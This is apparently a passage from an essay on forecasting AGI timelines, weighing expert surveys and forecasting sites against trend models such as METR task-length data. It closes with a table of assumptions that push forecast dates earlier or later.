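Some forecasters think surveys and forecasting questions should provide the main estimate. Others would build the estimate from measured trends and use the surveys only to check it.

Todd prefers to forecast from the causes of AI progress. His review for 80,000 Hours looked at company leaders, AI researchers, Metaculus, the 2022 superforecasters and Samotsvety, and found none of them especially reliable. He concludes only that expert opinion can't confirm or rule out AGI before 2030. The panels' record on benchmarks partly supports him, since most of their forecasts were too low. Trend data are also more current than surveys. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish its latest survey, while a new model's test results appear within weeks.

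The argument for starting with judgment is that the trend models have serious weaknesses too. Estimates of the human brain's computing power, a main input to Cotra's model, differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to such inputs can move the result by decades. Sarma and colleagues add that small teams build these models and that nobody has systematically replicated them. The models are also an unstable starting point, since Cotra's original report had a median of around 2050 and her own median two years later was 2040. People making an overall judgment can also consider factors that no model includes, such as regulation or a shortage of electricity.

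A forecaster who starts from a measured trend still has to estimate a lag, just as she does with a Metaculus question. Sarma and colleagues report that the length of task AI could complete half the time in METR's tests doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. On that trend, AI would manage week-long projects by the late 2020s, and on the faster recent trend by late 2026 or early 2027. But METR mostly tests software and research tasks, and a 50% success rate is far too low for most employers. So although the trend provides better data, it is still a proxy, and the forecaster has to estimate how much later AI could do "any office job".

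So the two approaches differ less than they seem to, and each is worth using where it is strongest. Trends are probably the better guide to when a proxy will be met in the next two or three years. The lag and the chance that progress stalls have to be estimated mostly by judgment. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious about extending trends. They think progress by 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, and they supplement the trends with scenarios and expert forecasts. Some of these forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, so a reader who already uses its surveys shouldn't count those forecasts as separate evidence.

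A check is useful only if it can change the forecast. If extrapolating trends gives 2031 and a survey gives 2045, the forecaster should look for the obstacle that the respondents have in mind. It might be robotics, which she can ignore if her target is office work, or something she has overlooked. She should also check that her probabilities are consistent. AI that can do every job can also do every office job, so she should never give the first a higher probability than the second by the same date. If she gives a 12% chance of reaching her target by 2028, she should be able to say what she would expect to see in 2027 if that were about to happen.

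### Which way each assumption pushes the date

The sizes below are rough, and several come from a single survey. They shouldn't be added together, because many of the assumptions overlap.

| Assumption | Effect on the date | Size, if known | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target arrives as soon as a narrow proxy is met | Too early | Seven years in the invented example, otherwise unknown | Use a distribution of lags |
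| The target can't arrive before the proxy | Too late | Unknown. One safety leader put the effect of including physical jobs at one to three years | Add the chance that the target comes first |
| The median lag can be added to the proxy's median | Too early in the example | Three years in the example | Sum over the proxy's dates |
| A median that assumes AGI happens this century is the overall median | Too early | About seven years for LEAP | Multiply by the chance that it happens |
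| "90% of tasks" is nearly the same as "all tasks" | Too early for "all" | 25 years between 90% and 99% (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | State the share with the date |
| Questions about tasks and about occupations are interchangeable | Earlier with tasks, later with occupations | 56 years (AI Impacts, 2024) | Report both dates |
| The form of the question doesn't matter | Earlier with fixed probabilities, later with fixed years | 17 years for HLMI (AI Impacts, 2023) | Use both forms |
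| Every forecast on a site is up to date | Too early | A quarter of the weak question's probability was on past dates in October 2026 | Remove past dates if no system qualifies |
| People who work on AGI or AI safety are typical experts | Probably too early | Unknown | Put the same question to other groups |
| Forecasts that agree are independent | Towards the shared view, with too narrow a range | Five forecasts are worth 1.7 if the correlation is 0.5 | Divide the weight among overlapping anchors |
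| A displayed median doesn't affect later answers | Towards the displayed date | 20 percentage points in the wheel experiment, unknown for AI | Write down an estimate before looking |
| The starting figure is current | Too late when AI has already improved | 9 of the 20 points by which forecasts for Cybench were too low | Look for newer results first |
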